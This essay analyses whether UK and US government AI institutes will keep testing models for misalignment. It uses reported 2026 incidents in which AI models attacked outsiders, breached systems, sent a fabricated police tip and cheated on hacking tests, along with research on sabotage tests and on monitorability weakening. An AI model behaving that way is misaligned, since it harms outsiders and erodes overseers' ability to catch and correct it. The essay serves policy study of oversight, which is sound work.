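Events in the second half of 2026 fit this well. In TechRadar, a Mitiga executive counted roughly 30 disclosed cases between July and October and said the true number was probably over 80. The Indian Express article *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists China's Moonshot AI among the developers that disclosed rogue or undesired behaviour. The American guidance on control incidents came out on 16 October, and the British study of Mythos 5 followed a week later.

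There is no evidence yet that governments will drop the subject, because the incidents are so recent. Anyone testing that claim should decide beforehand what counts as fading attention, such as six months in which no developer or tester discloses an uninstructed attack on an outsider. The incident-driven reading would then fail if the institutes published as many propensity tests in the six months after that lull as they had before it.

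The rule has to use the date of disclosure, because incidents can surface late. According to TechRadar, Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. A fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. If incidents continue without a break, nobody will be able to distinguish the incident-driven reading from the continuity reading, since both imply a steady supply of tests.

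### How would the readings have done in 2025?

In February 2025, someone who accepted the narrowing reading would have expected the British institute, AISI, to stop its work on loss of control. That prediction failed within a month. On 11 March AISI outlined its approach to technical solutions for "misuse and loss of control", and in April it published a paper on controlling AI agents that may be misaligned. The sabotage tests followed in November. A weaker prediction would have been largely correct in spring 2026, namely that the institute's posts on major new models would be about hacking.

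The continuity reading did better in Britain. It implied that the institute would continue with the safety cases on loss of control that it announced in August 2024. The only safety case on its blog since the renaming is about misuse, but in May 2025 its researchers published a sketch of an alignment safety case based on debate.

On the incident-driven reading, the institute should have published little about misaligned behaviour before the summer of 2026, but its first sabotage tests came about eight months earlier. It did start posting more often about what models do unasked. Its list has three such posts from the 16 months before July 2026 and four from the following four months. Three of those four concern the July attack or grew out of it.

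The institute published the fourth, the study of cheating in hacking tests, a week before it noticed the attack, so incidents seem to have sped up work it had already begun.

The American record is more favourable to the narrowing reading. In June 2025, that reading implied that the centre would assess hacking, weapons and adversaries' models, but not what American models do unasked. The centre's published tests have matched that closely. The post on cheating and the October guidance fit less well because both deal with uninstructed behaviour, but neither reports a test designed to measure it.

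The continuity reading implied that the centre would publish more reports like the joint ones on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, including tests of models' skill at AI development. The centre has published no such report on a new American model since it was renamed, so the prediction failed for publications. It may have continued these tests privately, so whether the prediction holds for the testing itself remains open. The lack of propensity tests does not count further against the reading, because there were no earlier ones to continue.

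The incident-driven reading has some support, because guidance arrived three months after the summer's first incidents. But NIST had already announced its workshop on AI incidents by March 2026. The incidents also led the American agencies to publish advice to companies, but the agencies have so far published no tests of their own.

Hardly anyone wrote these predictions down in 2025 with a date and a threshold, so it's easy to pick the version that matches what later happened. The incident-driven reading benefits most from this, because anyone who proposes it now already knows what happened in the summer of 2026.

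### Predictions for 2027

The table gives what each reading implies for publications during 2027. The last column shows whether the outcome would help to decide between them.

| What to look for | Narrowing | Continuity | Incident-driven | Does it separate the readings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK:** propensity tests of US companies' models | Only by-products of hacking tests | Several, throughout the year | Several, then few if incidents stop | Yes, but a lull is needed to tell the last two apart |
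| **UK:** misalignment measures in assessments of Chinese models | None | Some | Only after an incident with a Chinese model | Only if one appears |
| **UK:** results for developers other than Anthropic | Hacking and safeguards | Sabotage or similar tests too | Tests of models involved in incidents | Partly, because access also matters |
| **UK:** follow-up tests based on the October guidance | None | Possible | Possible, early in the year | Hardly, because the guidance is American |
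| **UK:** misalignment findings unrelated to hacking | None | Regular | Rare | Yes |
| **US:** propensity tests of US companies' models | None | Possible, but perhaps unpublished | One or two, early in the year | Only if one appears |
| **US:** misalignment measures in assessments of Chinese models | At most a search for backdoors | Counts of harmful acts nobody requested | Such counts after an incident with a Chinese model | Yes, if the centre publishes assessments at all |
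| **US:** results for developers other than Anthropic | Hacking and weapons | Reports like those of 2024 | Accounts of particular incidents | Partly, because of secrecy |
| **US:** follow-up tests based on the October guidance | Advice to companies only | Government tests of uninstructed actions | A few tests, then none | Tests would, more advice would not |
| **US:** misalignment findings unrelated to hacking | None | Some | Only after an incident outside hacking | Only if one appears |

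Several likely outcomes fit all three readings. Both institutes will almost certainly publish more hacking evaluations, and American agencies will probably issue more guidance. British results on new American models may also come late. According to Kelly, a senior US official told Politico that American agencies review new models before foreign partners do, and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". A gap in British results around a launch may therefore reflect lack of access.

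British findings unrelated to hacking are the best test in the table. A model that quietly does poor safety research sets off no alarm and makes no headlines, so a government that only reacts to incidents has little reason to look for it. A government that cares only about misuse also has little reason to look.

One such finding has already appeared in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether people can still catch a model doing something undesirable, for instance by having another model review its actions and written reasoning. Since May the British institute has tracked the properties that make this possible in models it tests before release. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The institute took up the subject before the July attack, and that timing favours the continuity reading,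 although Taylor and colleagues cite the attack as a reason oversight matters. The study measured how easily people could catch misbehaviour, so it isn't a propensity test.

For the United States, the Chinese models are the better test because the centre can run the open ones without permission. Moonshot's disclosure also gives it a reason to look for unrequested harm. If the centre publishes three more assessments that report hacking scores but don't count unrequested harm, the narrowing reading will be considerably stronger.

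A test based on the October guidance could be simple. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies suggest planting canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. For the sales report, a tester could leave a fake administrator's password in a folder the job does not require and count how often the model uses it. The same method would work for the unauthorised payments and messages that The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists among the agencies' examples.

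### How far should one result move the odds?

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that someone thinks the narrowing and continuity readings are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. The rule for updating them, known as Bayes' rule, is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation under continuity ÷ chance of it under narrowing)

An institute that publishes every test it runs would have a 0.2 chance of running something like the sales-report test during the year under narrowing, and a 0.8 chance under continuity. If the test appears, even odds become 4 to 1 for continuity (1 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2), a probability of 80 per cent. If the year ends without one, the odds become 4 to 1 for narrowing, because the chance of seeing no such test is 0.8 under narrowing and 0.2 under continuity.

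If the institute publishes only one in ten of its tests under either reading, the chance of seeing nothing in a year is 1 − (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.98 under narrowing and 1 − (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.92 under continuity. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of about 1.07 to 1 for narrowing. Seeing nothing for a year would therefore raise the probability of narrowing from 50 to about 52 per cent.

A published test from the same secretive institute would still be strong evidence. The chance of seeing one is 0.02 under narrowing and 0.08 under continuity, so the odds would move to 4 to 1 for continuity, as they did for the open institute.

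Five such years of silence would raise the probability of narrowing to about 58 per cent if each year were independent evidence. The actual increase would be smaller, because a single order to stop publishing could explain all five years.

The American centre is much closer to the secretive institute in the example, but the British one doesn't publish everything either. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, from January 2026, counted 22 models that the institute had evaluated but not named, and only two with detailed published results. The count overlooks the sabotage tests of November 2025, but it shows why one missing British test is weaker evidence than it would be for the open institute in the example.

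Adding the incident-driven reading changes the result. Suppose that all three readings start at one in three and that there has been a recent incident, so the chance of a propensity test is 0.8 under both continuity and the incident-driven reading. If the test appears, the probability of narrowing falls from 33 to 11 per cent, and each of the other two rises to 44 per cent. A British test published in January 2027 would therefore be strong evidence against narrowing, but it would not show whether the institute's interest will last.

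### Plans already announced

A second edition of the British institute's Frontier AI Trends Report may soon help test these readings. The first came out in December 2025, and Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the institute hoped it would be the first of many. That edition had a chapter on loss of control and found no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the models tested. A second edition could hardly repeat that finding after July 2026. If the institute drops the chapter or covers only attacks on computer networks, that would support the narrowing reading. New results on sabotage or deception outside hacking would support the continuity reading.

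Sabotage tests of Google's models would provide another check. The published tests cover none of these models, so a result for one would reduce their dependence on Anthropic. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. He spoke of identifying risks and testing safeguards, which could mean almost any kind of test. AISI's partnership with Microsoft, announced in May, covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience, and the announcement's summary does not mention alignment.

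The institute also plans to develop technical best practice with industry. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the institute's October paper on the subject as guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models. More guidance of this kind would be consistent with every reading.

More British hacking results are likely too. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after the July attack and resumed most evaluation work at the end of September. It now monitors evaluations as they run, so staff should notice more uninstructed actions during hacking tests even if nobody plans new tests of misalignment. A rise in reports of these actions would therefore be weak evidence of wider interest in misalignment.

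In May 2026 the British institute agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, which still uses the older name, AI Safety Institute. If the Australian institute publishes much more on misalignment, relative to its size, than the British one, the security framing will look more important. If it too publishes mostly hacking tests, the framing will look less important.

American plans are vaguer. According to MeriTalk, NIST wants to set up a group of outside organisations to run workshops and exercises on AI incidents. It also plans to study how companies should log and trace what AI systems do, and has set no deadlines. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that later phases of the work on incidents may address how developers train and evaluate agents. It also mentions a NIST testbed, launched in July, that measures models' performance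 on data developers can't access. The testbed should stop models from looking up the answers, but it doesn't measure what they do without being asked.

For an agency that publishes so little, a job advertisement for someone to design propensity tests, or a budget line for them, would be better evidence than another year without reports. Funding only for classified hacking tests would favour the narrowing reading.

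The testing could also move outside government. Under the accord that President Trump and technology executives agreed in September 2026, companies will work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. This is close to a definition of testing for misalignment. The companies also said they would work to keep their tools from hacking systems "in unintended ways". Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", so he may be content to leave this testing to the auditors. American models could then undergo regular propensity tests while the government's own centre published none, and the narrowing reading would still be right about the centre.
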